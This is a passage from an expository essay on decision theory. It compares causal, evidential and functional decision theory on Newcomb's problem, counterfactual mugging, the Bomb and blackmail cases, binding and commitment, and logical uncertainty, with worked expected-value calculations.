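U(Bet 1) = −$1

U(Bet 2) = c × $1 − (1 − c) × $10 = $11c − $10

Bet 2 is better only if c is above 9/11, or about 82%. If Suzie starts out undecided, with c at one half, Bet 2 is worth −$4.50 and she should take Bet 1. So causalists who agree about the formula can give her three different answers without making a mistake in logic.

Gallow rejects both ways of choosing between the past and the laws. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (2022) defends the view that if a person had chosen differently, no law would have been violated and the initial conditions would have been the same. A choice influences neither the laws nor the initial conditions, and Gallow thinks the conditionals that matter for decisions hold fixed whatever a choice doesn't influence. Schwarz is not convinced, as he explains in his post on Gallow's theory.

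### News from the future

Gallow's *Decision and foreknowledge* tests CDT on agents who have reliable information about the future. Santa has left one present for the agent and one for her sister, and one contains a toy and the other coal. The agent has a sticker, which she can put on either present without changing who opens it. An oracle, who sees the future as other people remember the past, tells her that the present with the sticker will turn out to contain the toy. Gallow asks whether she should put the sticker on her own present.

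The sticker makes no difference to who gets the toy, so CDT gives the agent no reason to prefer either present. It can seem to make a difference because people who consider acting differently usually hold fixed everything that led up to the choice, which here includes the oracle's announcement. If the announcement has to stay true, moving the sticker would move the toy. Gallow replies that the agent can't hold fixed everything in her causal past, because her own choice is part of it. The choice influences which present has the sticker, which influences what the oracle says, which may in turn influence the choice. She should instead imagine that nothing influenced her choice and then work out its effects. If Santa gave her the toy and she put the sticker on her sister's present, the present with the sticker would contain coal.

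Another of Gallow's examples has the structure of Newcomb's problem without the dominance argument. The agent may take the left box or the right box, and their contents are identical. If the predictor, who is always right, predicted "left", each box contains $100. If she predicted "right", each contains $10. EDT values the left box at $100 and the right box at $10, so it recommends paying up to $90 to take the left one. CDT regards the two boxes as equally good. Gallow admits that taking the left box seems attractive but calls this an illusion of control, because the agent controls what she should believe about the money, not how much there is. If the agent paid $90 for the left box, a friend who could see $100 in both boxes would know that she could have taken the same amount from the right box for free.

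FDT agrees with EDT here if the predictor ran the agent's decision function. FDT's supporters can accept everything the friend sees. They will say that the friend is looking at $100 because the agent's function returns "left", and that we shouldn't imagine a different output while leaving the money where it is. The friend knows more than the agent about the boxes, but no more about what the agent should suppose when imagining a different output.

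### The decision as a cause

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until a few years before he published *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012). He now recommends taking one box but says he is still a causal decision theorist. He adds a variable to the causal graph for the agent's decision state, meaning the beliefs, desires and intention that produce her act. Most causal graphs of decisions omit this variable.

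Spohn's model develops one by Eells, in which some unknown common cause influences both the prediction and the agent's decision state. As in the tickle defence, her knowledge of her own state screens off her act from the prediction, so she should take both boxes. Spohn suggests that the common cause may be nothing more mysterious than the decision state itself:

| | What influences the prediction | What influences the act | Recommendation |
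|---|---|---|---|
| Eells | An unknown common cause | The same cause, through the decision state | Two boxes |
| Spohn | The decision state | The decision state | One box |

Spohn finds the idea more convincing in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers a person $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her sick for a few hours. A brain scanner will check her intention, and the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks. By noon she will have no reason to drink, so it seems she can't honestly intend to. Spohn answers that this assumes she decides at noon, but the scientist asked her to decide before midnight. An early decision causes both the scanner reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, she should decide to drink, and then do so tomorrow without reconsidering.

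If we then remove the decision state from the graph, an arrow remains from the act to the earlier prediction. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow". It looks like backwards causation but only shows that the act and the prediction have a common cause.

A two-boxer might reply that the decision state in Spohn's graph screens off the act from the prediction just as it does in Eells's. Spohn even requires the agent to be certain which decision state she is in. If she knows that she has decided on one box, she should expect a full box, and taking both would get her another $1,000. Spohn answers that this self-knowledge has no role in determining which act is best, so she should evaluate her acts using the graph without it. But much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether she may set aside what she knows about her decision.

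Timing is also a problem, because most people in Newcomb's problem hear about it only after the predictor has acted, so it is unclear what early decision the predictor could have detected. Spohn suggests that a rational person was committed to taking one box all along and discovers this when she deliberates, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

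Spohn and FDT both have the agent consider something that gives rise to her act and also affects the prediction. Spohn's decision state is a physical state that could have been different, so a logically omniscient agent can suppose that it was. His argument for taking one box also requires this state to cause the prediction. Neither twin's decision state causes the other's, so the argument doesn't by itself give Twinky a reason to stay silent.

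Spohn and FDT seem to disagree about smoking too. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, Spohn agrees with CDT and FDT that someone with the desire should smoke. But if the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, he thinks a rational person wouldn't have the desire, and so wouldn't smoke. FDT treats desires as inputs to the decision function, so it would presumably tell someone who already has the desire to smoke, since abstaining wouldn't protect her.

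### Choosing as a successful agent would

Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reads Spohn as recommending that people commit themselves in advance. If an agent knows that the predictor is coming and can make her future self automatically take one box, everyone agrees that she should. Perhaps she should do this even if she doesn't know whether she will ever meet a predictor. Schwarz is willing to accept that a rational agent might end up taking one box this way, but denies that she would be deciding to. She would be carrying out a plan, like someone in the toxin puzzle who drinks the toxin without reconsidering.

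One could go further and say that agents should deliberately choose whatever successful agents are disposed to choose. Schwarz places FDT, Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, and a theory of Christopher Meacham's in this family. David Gauthier took a similar step in moral philosophy. He argued that people disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves will get better opportunities to cooperate, and that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is rational to act on it.

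Causalists usually reject that last inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise, similar to MacAskill's global CDT, on which the disposition to take one box is rational but the act is not. Someone who takes both boxes may have failed to prepare properly, but we can judge her act only by the circumstances she is now in, and by that standard she chose well.

A disposition is a contingent feature of a person, so this approach doesn't require impossible suppositions either. But it must limit which successes count. People who abstain in the smoking lesion problem are healthier than smokers, but not because of their disposition to abstain. FDT doesn't treat their better health as a reason to abstain, but its recommendations can depend on much more than the agent's own dispositions, as in Schwarz's case of the man deciding whether to have children. A theory that considered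 only the effects of the man's own disposition would not have implied that he should have them, since his disposition had no effect on his father.

### Why aren't you rich?

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with more money. Lewis replied in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981) that the predictor rewards irrationality by filling the second box for people who are going to choose badly, and that a rational person can't do anything about this. Spohn accepted this reply for decades but now thinks it sounds self-pitying. In his view, rationality must be of a poor sort if it leaves rational people complaining about what irrational people earn.

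In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz defends Lewis's reply by looking at what each person was offered. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and a two-boxer who got $1,000 would have had nothing by taking only one. Each chose between some amount and $1,000 more, and only the two-boxer took the larger amount. On this argument, the fact that one-boxers end up richer is no reason to take one box, just as the fact that first-class passengers are richer than economy passengers is no reason to buy a first-class ticket to get rich.

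Comparing winnings can also favor CDT over EDT. Schwarz discusses the betting case by Frank Arntzenius mentioned earlier, where the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, EDT compares $1 with $2 and recommends the Red Sox. If she hears that it will lose, EDT compares −$2 with −$1 and recommends the Red Sox again. CDT recommends the Yankees either way. Over many games, the average results are:

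Yankees: 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70

Red Sox: 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70

Ahmed answers that we should judge a choice by what the agent could foresee from what she knew when she made it. Someone who knows her bet will win can foresee that she will get more by betting on the Red Sox. Schwarz thinks this assumes what Ahmed wants to prove, because judging choices by what one can expect conditional on making them is just EDT.

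The disagreement is about when two people face the same choice. If having the same information is enough, one-boxers do better in Newcomb's problem. If the second box must also have the same contents, as Schwarz prefers, two-boxers do better by exactly $1,000. FDT's supporters count even people who can see different amounts in the boxes as facing the same choice, though Schwarz isn't sure what their general rule is. He admits he has no neutral argument for his own rule and thinks nobody else has one either. Knowing more mathematics wouldn't provide one, since all sides can agree about how much everyone earned.

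### Newcomb's Revenge

Perhaps it is fairer to compare whole lives than single choices. Schwarz grants that an engineer trying to build a successful agent would care about which choices she would be offered as well as how she would choose. But he denies that one-boxers would always do better, and gives Newcomb's Revenge as a counterexample. The agent again sees $1,000 in a transparent box and may take either the opaque box or both. A demon has tried to find out what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put $1 million in the opaque box if she would take two boxes there, or nothing if she would take one.

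Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, since a disposition to take one there earns nothing extra. If the predictor and the demon are never wrong, the results are:

| What she would do in the original problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take two boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

An agent who will face only one of these problems would do better as a one-boxer if the probability that she will face the original is above roughly 50.03%. Schwarz thinks that without more information about the world, we can't say which problem she is more likely to face.

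Yudkowsky and Soares claim an advantage for FDT in problems where the outcome depends only on what the agent does and would do. The second problem, Newcomb's Revenge, seems to meet that condition, because the demon responds to what she would do in front of the original boxes, whichever theory leads her to do it. This counts against the objection, which supporters of FDT might raise, that the problem is unfair.

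A commenter under Schwarz's post makes the better reply that problems like the original are common and problems like the Revenge are rare. People often judge others' character before trusting them with money or power, and those who would abuse the trust don't get it, while few people set out to reward the untrustworthy. Schwarz agrees that such cases may be common if people care only about money or years in prison, but he points out that real people also care about integrity, their reputations and each other. Such people can cooperate while following CDT, as in Twinky's case. Which disposition has the best results is therefore an empirical question that depends on how often people meet each kind of problem and what they care about.

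FDT's advice depends on whether the agent also expects to face Newcomb's Revenge. Suppose an FDT agent faces the original boxes and is certain that the demon will have her play Newcomb's Revenge tomorrow. If her function returns "two boxes" today, she gets $999,000 less today and $1,000,000 more tomorrow than if it returned "one box", so under FDT she should take both boxes.

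## Choosing by what one believed before looking

In most of the problems so far, the agent learns nothing about the prediction before she chooses. When she does learn something first, FDT differs from CDT in a second way. Under both CDT and EDT, she updates by ruling out the possibilities her observations contradict and comparing her options in those that remain. FDT in its published form is updateless, so she follows the policy that looked best before she observed anything, whatever she then sees. The two methods can recommend different choices only if she was unsure of something beforehand, but uncertainty about a coin toss can be enough.

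Yudkowsky and Soares build this into their formula by giving the agent's function a separate output for each observation. Suppose the agent sees that a box is full. Under CDT, she conditions on this fact and then intervenes on her act. Under FDT, she intervenes on what her function returns for the input "full", without conditioning on the box being full. That output may affect whether she sees a full box at all.

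### Two full boxes

Their main example, which they credit to Gary Drescher, is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the second box if and only if she expects the agent, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 behind. The agent sees $1,000 in one box and $1,000,000 in the other.

CDT recommends taking both, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. So does EDT, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. For FDT, let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty. Then:

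U(one box if full) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10

U(two boxes if full) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990

The agent has no reason to leave $1,000 behind for an empty box, so q should be 1. The values are then $990,010 and $11,000, so FDT recommends taking only the second box, even though the agent can see that she would get $1,000 more by taking both.

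Yudkowsky and Soares give several arguments for this. With enough warning, followers of CDT and EDT would both bind themselves to take one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is also rational to do it without being bound. They also point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold. The blindfold would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000 if the predictor knew about it and filled the box as in the original problem. It seems odd for a rational agent to pay $900,000 to avoid seeing what is in front of her.

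Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the two transparent boxes with a case of Derek Parfit's. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift to the city if she will pay $1,000 when they arrive. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, a follower of CDT or EDT would gain nothing by paying. She knows this in the desert, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000 to her, the case has the same structure as the transparent boxes. Yet some philosophers think she should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions about these cases depend too much on how the story is told. They allow that morality may be responsible, since it seems wrong to cheat someone who has saved your life. That is a good reason to pay the driver, but it doesn't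 apply to the boxes.

All of this applies even to an agent who knows every logical truth. Suppose she was unsure, before she looked, whether the predictor would make a mistake. CDT still recommends taking two boxes. Updateless CDT, which is based on what her physical disposition causes, recommends taking one if that disposition influenced the prediction. Any repaired version of FDT that stays updateless and keeps the link with the prediction also recommends taking one.

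### A coin toss she has already lost

People who would leave the $1,000 behind usually find a full box, so the policy makes them rich in the actual world. Paying does not enrich the agent in the actual world in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, an honest being that can predict what the agent would do, tells her that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. Her decision has no other consequences.

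Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

U(pay on tails) = 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

U(refuse on tails) = $0

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT does too, since paying would only be evidence about what Omega would have done if the coin had landed heads. Updateless versions of both theories recommend paying, as FDT does, if the agent's disposition influences Omega's prediction.

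A logically omniscient agent could not have deduced how a physical coin would land, so the policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her too. If Omega had bet on a digit of pi instead, she would have known the result all along. Even if she and Omega agree about every logical truth and every fact about the coin, she still has to decide whether $10,000 she could have won is a reason to give up $100 now.

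One argument for paying uses a symmetrical version of the game. However the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other result. An agent who always pays gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, and one who always refuses gains nothing. But this argument is weaker than it looks, because in the symmetrical game, paying on heads is evidence that the agent would also have paid on tails, so EDT can recommend paying even if she updates on the coin. In Nesov's version, no reward can follow her payment, and she could consistently say that she doesn't care how much she would have won on heads.

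### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's main objection to FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* is a case with much higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. A long-dead predictor, whose error rate was one in a trillion trillion, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The agent sees a bomb in Left and reads in a note that the predictor expected her to take Right. If the agent takes Left, she will burn slowly to death. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her behavior again.

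CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 for Right. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb.

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, points out in the comments that this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty Left box, she would have taken Left, so a bomb in the real agent's Left box means the predictor made a mistake. The best policy is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when it contains a bomb, and an updateless agent who sees the bomb would also take Right. The theories disagree only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

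In that version, let B be the loss in dollars that would be as bad as burning to death. An agent whose policy is to take Left even when she sees a bomb has a one in 10^24 chance of burning, and otherwise finds an empty box and pays nothing. An agent whose policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb almost always has to pay $100. Before she looks, the first policy is therefore better if:

B / 10^24 < $100

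FDT recommends taking Left if the agent considers burning to death less bad than losing about $10^26. An agent who considers it worse should take Right under FDT too. This doesn't answer the objection, since MacAskill could make the predictor more reliable, but it shows that FDT takes the bomb's harm into account.

A commenter adds that someone who saw the bomb would more likely be misinformed about the predictor than the victim of such a rare mistake. Even a small doubt of this kind matters if the agent had it from the start. Suppose she thought there was a one in a billion chance that Left would contain a bomb whatever her policy was. Taking Left would then be the better policy only if burning to death were less bad than losing about $100 billion. Most people would probably think death is worse, so an FDT agent with ordinary doubts about her sources would take Right. MacAskill's case requires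 her to have no such doubts.

In all three cases, the ranking of the options reverses when the agent looks:

| | Value before she looks | Value after she looks |
|---|---|---|
| Two full boxes: take one | $990,010 | $1,000,000 |
| Two full boxes: take both | $11,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Coin landed tails: pay | $4,950 | −$100 |
| Coin landed tails: refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Bomb in Left: take Left | −B / 10^24 | −B |
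| Bomb in Left: take Right | About −$100 | −$100 |

MacAskill thinks we should judge her options by their values after she looks. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs says that when an agent is certain of the state of the world and of what each option will get her, she should choose the option that gets her the most. She needs no theory of uncertainty, because nothing relevant is uncertain. FDT violates this principle in the Bomb case. One might object that a careful agent is never completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever is part of her evidence, and that a similar principle for agents who are nearly certain would raise the same problem for FDT.

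### The best plan in a game tree

Demski defends FDT's recommendation with an idea from game theory. A game tree branches at every chance event and every choice, and each path through it ends in a payoff. Points in the tree that a player can't tell apart belong to the same information state. A plan assigns one choice to each information state, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected value at the start of the game.

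Counterfactual mugging can be drawn as a game with one player:

1. Omega tosses a coin.
2. On tails, it asks the player for $100, and she pays or refuses.
3. On heads, it simulates her being asked for $100, and the simulation pays or refuses. Omega gives her $10,000 if the simulation pays.

The player and the simulation have the same information, so a plan must make the same choice for both. The plan to pay loses $100 on one branch and gains $10,000 on the other, while the plan to refuse gains and loses nothing on either. Because the tree has a branch for each choice, the player can compare the plans without supposing that a mathematical function returns something it doesn't. A logically omniscient player can calculate that paying is the better plan.

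According to Demski, FDT's advice in games like this is to follow the best plan. CDT also requires each choice to be best from the point the player has reached, which game theorists call subgame-optimality. Demski doesn't claim that this account covers games with several players or agents with logical uncertainty. It also assumes that the simulation's choice and the player's are the same. A causal decision theorist might object that the simulation is a chance event that the player's choice doesn't affect. This objection doesn't apply if the player adopts a plan before Omega examines her, because the plan then causes the prediction. Causal and functional decision theorists would still disagree about whether she should carry out the plan after the coin lands tails.

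MacAskill has another objection to judging choices by what one believed at the start. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. It seems that, by his old beliefs, he should still choose avocado. Demski replies that this confuses an act with a policy, because even by those old beliefs, the best policy was to choose whichever sandwich he turned out to prefer.

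The reply can be put more generally. Let x be an observation, and let V(x, a) be the expected value of doing a after observing x. In most problems, the value of a policy is:

U(policy) = Σ P(x) × V(x, policy(x))

The sum has one term for each observation the agent might make. Her act after an observation affects only that term, so she gets the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as an agent who updates does anyway. The formula fails in counterfactual mugging because her winnings on heads depend on what she would do on tails. Choosing a policy before looking and choosing an act after updating can therefore disagree only when her payoff after one observation depends on what she would have done after another.

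Demski thinks complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet because one lost it. An agent who follows FDT's policy avoids both the bomb and the $100 charge in all but one in a trillion trillion cases. But a gambler who has lost has no further choice to make, whereas the agent can still take Right, so a closer comparison is with a gambler who can refuse to pay after losing. Refusing would save him money, but nobody who foresaw it would have accepted his bet. The bet is therefore available only to people who would pay, just as an empty Left box is available only to people who would take Left. A causal decision theorist already agrees that this makes the policy good to have, but she denies that it gives the agent a reason to take Left and burn to death.

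Demski also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. If someone offered an agent a choice between burning to death and paying $100, with no predictor involved, FDT would recommend paying. CDT and EDT treat this as the same choice as the one in Bomb because the outcomes are the same. Demski considers them different problems because in Bomb the agent's policy also affects how likely she is to see a bomb. Guaranteed Payoffs treats this difference as irrelevant, so the principle will seem obvious to someone who doubts that the difference matters, but not to someone who accepts FDT. Either side seems unlikely to persuade the other without further argument.

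### Caring only about the copy one is

Dai gives a reason for taking Right that doesn't rely on Guaranteed Payoffs. If the simulation sees a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Suppose she cares only about whichever of the two she is. If she is simulated, the simulation will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is the real person, taking Left will burn her to death. So she should take Right.

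Updateless theories of Dai's kind can't represent what she cares about, because they assign values to complete histories of the world, and her values also depend on which person in the history is her. Such a theory treats her as if she cared about her copies, so it recommends that the simulation take Left for the sake of the real person. Dai thinks people plausibly do have selfish values of this kind, which may be part of why Left seems so wrong to them.

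One commenter replies that even an agent with these values would want to bind herself to take Left before opening her eyes. Dai agrees, but imagines her answering that she didn't bind herself, and that taking Right is now rational given what she cares about. Dai doesn't know how to answer her without showing that her values are mistaken. The commenter then suggests giving her new values over complete histories, which count only copies that have already failed to bind themselves and seen the bomb. An updateless agent with those values would take Right. Dai replies that these differ from her original values, and that she might reasonably hesitate to adopt them.

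This argument seems to work only for some predictors. Another commenter notes that the predictor might not need a simulation that could wonder who it is. If the predictor used a few equations instead, the agent would know that she was the real person. She might still refuse to take Left because she doesn't care what would have happened to her in circumstances that didn't arise. That is also the reason for refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging, and it doesn't depend on copies. Logical omniscience wouldn't change what she cares about in either case.

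### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz makes the same objection as MacAskill with a more familiar case. A man has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, and the man knows he will never face another such threat. Schwarz thinks he should clearly pay. FDT recommends refusing because this makes threats less likely, but Schwarz objects that the man has already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

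A case from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how reliable the blackmailer has to be. She has started a program that will publish a secret, at a cost of $1,000,000 to the agent, unless the agent pays her $1,000. Someone who would pay always gets the threat and loses $1,000. Someone who would refuse gets it only if the blackmailer makes a mistake. If the chance of this is e, then:

Expected loss from paying = $1,000

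Expected loss from refusing = e × $1,000,000

FDT recommends refusing if e is less than 0.001. At 0.0009, for example, refusing costs $900 on average. CDT and EDT recommend paying however small e is, since the threat has already arrived. Schwarz's man has to pay only $1, so if ruin would also cost him $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one in a million people who refuse.

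Some of Schwarz's commenters say that his example is impossible, because a blackmailer would never threaten someone who follows FDT. That would be true if the blackmailer were a perfect predictor, but Schwarz's blackmailer can make mistakes. A reader passed on another reply to Schwarz, that a man about to refuse should suspect he is only a hypothetical version of himself in the blackmailer's mind. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he can do would make him hypothetical. He admits, though, that he can't prove his verdict from premises both sides accept.

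Nate Soares explains the idea less mysteriously in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an exchange with an anonymous commenter. A predictor has to consider what an agent would do in various situations before she knows which of them will arise. If she considers threatening someone and concludes that he would refuse, she doesn't threaten him, so his willingness to refuse protects him without his ever having to refuse. This seems to explain correctly why the disposition is useful, but it is less helpful to someone who has already received a threat that the blackmailer sent by mistake.

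Schwarz's Procreation case, in which a man decides whether to have children, is stranger. FDT recommends that he have them and be miserable, although he knows that he exists and that nothing he decides can change that. This recommendation requires both of FDT's departures from CDT, because the man must suppose that his father's choice varies with his own and ignore the fact that he has already been born.

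Schwarz points out that an FDT agent in this position has a much worse life than a CDT agent. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what we assume about their fathers. Suppose a happy life without children is worth 10, a miserable life with them is worth 2, and not existing is worth 0. If both agents had fathers who followed FDT, the FDT agent gets 2 and the CDT agent gets 10. If each had a father who followed the same theory as his son, the FDT agent still gets 2, but the CDT agent gets 0 because his father had no children. A defender of FDT can say that the second comparison is the right one because it compares the theories without giving the CDT agent the benefit of an FDT father, but the man in Schwarz's story is not choosing which theory his father followed.

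A commenter argues that the story is inconsistent. If the father had children only because his own father faced the same choice, the same must be true of the grandfather, and so on. The first man in the line would have had no such reason to have children, so the line would never have started. This is a problem if every generation must choose alike, but Schwarz says only that the man would probably not exist if FDT recommended against having children.

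A more serious difficulty for FDT is what "before looking" means here. In counterfactual mugging, the agent could have wanted, before the toss, to be someone who pays. But the man never wondered whether he would exist, so an updateless theory has to use beliefs he never held to recommend that he have children.

### Binding and commitment

Meacham proposed an updateless theory several years before FDT. In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), Meacham responds to Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who had argued that it is no objection to a decision theory if its followers do badly only because they can't bind themselves. One of their examples has no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she will lose 10 if she accepts infinitely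 many pieces. No single piece makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she always does better by taking the next one. She takes them all and ends up 9 worse off than if she had refused every piece. If she could bind herself, she would take only a large finite number.

Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has an extra option, so she faces a different problem. It is no defense of a theory's advice in one situation that the advice would be fine in another. He describes an alternative called cohesive decision theory, which tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do. The value of a strategy is:

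U(strategy) = Σ P0(w | strategy) × u0(w)

Here w is a possible world, P0 gives the agent's initial credences, and u0 gives her initial utilities. The vertical bar stands for ordinary conditional probability in the evidential version and for causal supposition in the causal version. A strategy is a contingent fact about how she behaves, so a logically omniscient agent can use either version.

The two versions show that updateless choice is separate from FDT's other departure from CDT. With transparent boxes, the evidential version recommends taking only the second box. But if the predictor made her prediction before the agent was born, the agent could not have influenced it even by committing to a choice at the first opportunity, so the causal version recommends taking both. FDT recommends taking only the second box here too, if the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. So updateless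 CDT and FDT can still disagree about what an omniscient agent should do, for the same reason that CDT and FDT disagree about twins.

People often ask Meacham why an agent should care what her initial credences recommended, now that she knows more. He answers that the question assumes the rational act is whatever maximizes expected utility by her current credences, which is the claim his theory disputes. He adds that what she has learned still affects what she should do, because a strategy can recommend different acts for different evidence.

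It is less clear which credences count as initial. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the first ones an agent ever had, and prefers the credences she ought to have with no evidence at all. These would leave the existence of the man in Procreation uncertain, though he never held them himself. The advice would then also depend on what a person with no evidence should believe, which philosophers have not settled. Meacham acknowledges another problem. According to CDT and EDT, an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar if she didn't drink, but who expects to give in, should stay at home. According to cohesive decision theory, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

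The July 2026 proposal to treat FDT as a theory of commitment keeps FDT's recommendations but changes what they mean. Under this proposal, an agent makes a general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever she would have wanted to be committed to. An agent who has done this pays the driver in the city and refuses the blackmailer. In the Bomb case she takes Left, but nobody has to call this rational. The theory of commitment determines when to make oneself act irrationally, and leaves the question of which acts are rational to decision theory. Whether a real person could keep such a commitment while looking at a bomb is an empirical question.

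This is an attractive way to describe what the two sides share, and it is close to MacAskill's view that the best disposition can produce an irrational act. It differs from Meacham's theory mainly because Meacham calls the act itself rational. It doesn't completely reconcile CDT with FDT, though, because an agent may not have committed herself in time. The anonymous commenter in the exchange with Soares accepts that FDT has the best policy in advance, but thinks that an agent who cares about her own future should then do whatever is best given what she has learned. Soares answers that a follower of CDT should at least commit herself now to act like an FDT agent in every problem that begins later, though this doesn't cover problems that have already begun.

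Soares illustrates this with a researcher who has a copy of a wealthy AI system's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, and will deactivate it if the system pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the system will pay. Beforehand, the system can change its own code so that it would refuse. If it follows CDT, it doesn't make this change, because the researcher's prediction is based on the old copy, which the change can't affect. It then pays the $100 million. FDT recommends refusing, since the system's present decision and the researcher's prediction both depend on what the original program does.

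## Disputes that do depend on logical uncertainty

CDT and FDT disagree about counterfactual mugging with a physical coin even if the agent knows every logical truth. If Omega bets on a mathematical fact instead, the theories can agree about such an agent, which is the best evidence that logical uncertainty explains their dispute. Logical uncertainty also affects several other problems, but it doesn't always make the theories disagree.

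### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaced the coin in his counterfactual mugging problem with a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and asks her for $100 because the digit is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would hand over the $100 for an even digit.

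Suppose the agent had not calculated the digit before Omega arrived, and was 50% confident that it was even. Given that credence, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it does with a coin. Now that she knows the digit, CDT recommends refusing. FDT recommends paying if she is meant to ignore what she has learned about mathematics as well as about coins.

A logically omniscient agent has always known that the digit is 8, so a policy of paying has always been worth −$100 to her. Being updateless makes no difference because she never had credences that favored the bet, so FDT and CDT both recommend refusing. The payoffs and the rule for evaluating policies are the same as before, and only her prior for the digit has changed.

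It is easy to bring the dispute back, however. Nesov notes that Omega could choose the place of the digit at random. Suppose it might choose either the 10,000th digit, which is 8, or the 10,001st, which is 5. If it chooses the 10,001st, it works out what the agent would have done if it had chosen the other. An omniscient agent knows both digits but not which one Omega will choose, so her uncertainty is empirical:

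| What decides the bet | Agent | Value of a policy of paying | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin | Any | $4,950 | Refuse | Pay |
| The 10,000th digit | Hasn't calculated it beforehand | $4,950 | Refuse | Pay |
| The 10,000th digit | Omniscient | −$100 | Refuse | Refuse |
| A digit at a random place | Omniscient | $4,950 | Refuse | Pay |

A comment in *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* similarly suggests that the agent can ask why Omega used a particular number and what others it might have used, instead of asking what would have happened if that number had been different.

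With a fixed digit, it is also unclear what Omega is predicting. Nesov imagines that Omega edits the agent's program so that every test of whether the digit is odd returns the opposite answer, then runs the rest. Dai asks in the comments whether this would still work if the bet were about whether 0 is even. On reflection, Dai thinks there is no objective answer to what an agent would do if a mathematical truth were false, so Omega's answer depends on arbitrary details of its own program. But there is an objective answer to what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even, because Omega can run the agent's program with that input.

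But a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that an agent who checked the digit would discover the lie. An omniscient agent would know without checking. If the digit is odd and she hears that it is even, she can conclude that she is in a simulation and agree to pay, which costs her nothing. If the digit really is even, she can refuse. She would therefore do better than a limited agent who has to treat the two situations alike.

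A limited agent still has a good argument for paying. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* supposes that she has to write her decision program before she can calculate the digit. She would probably want the program to pay even when given a proof that the digit is even. It is harder to say how much mathematics she should ignore in general, since she was once unsure about the 10,000th digit of pi but probably never about whether 0 is even.

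Demski says in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) that nobody has a satisfactory account of being updateless about logic. He suggests judging a strategy by its average result over a series of problems. If Omega asks about successive digits of pi, half of which are even, an agent who always pays averages $4,950 per digit, while one who always refuses averages $0. But if the series contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, so the advice depends on which series the problem belongs to. Demski compares his method to pretending not to know which problem in the series one faces. An omniscient agent could pretend this too, so if the method justifies paying, it does so without relying on logical uncertainty.

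### Calculating the prediction

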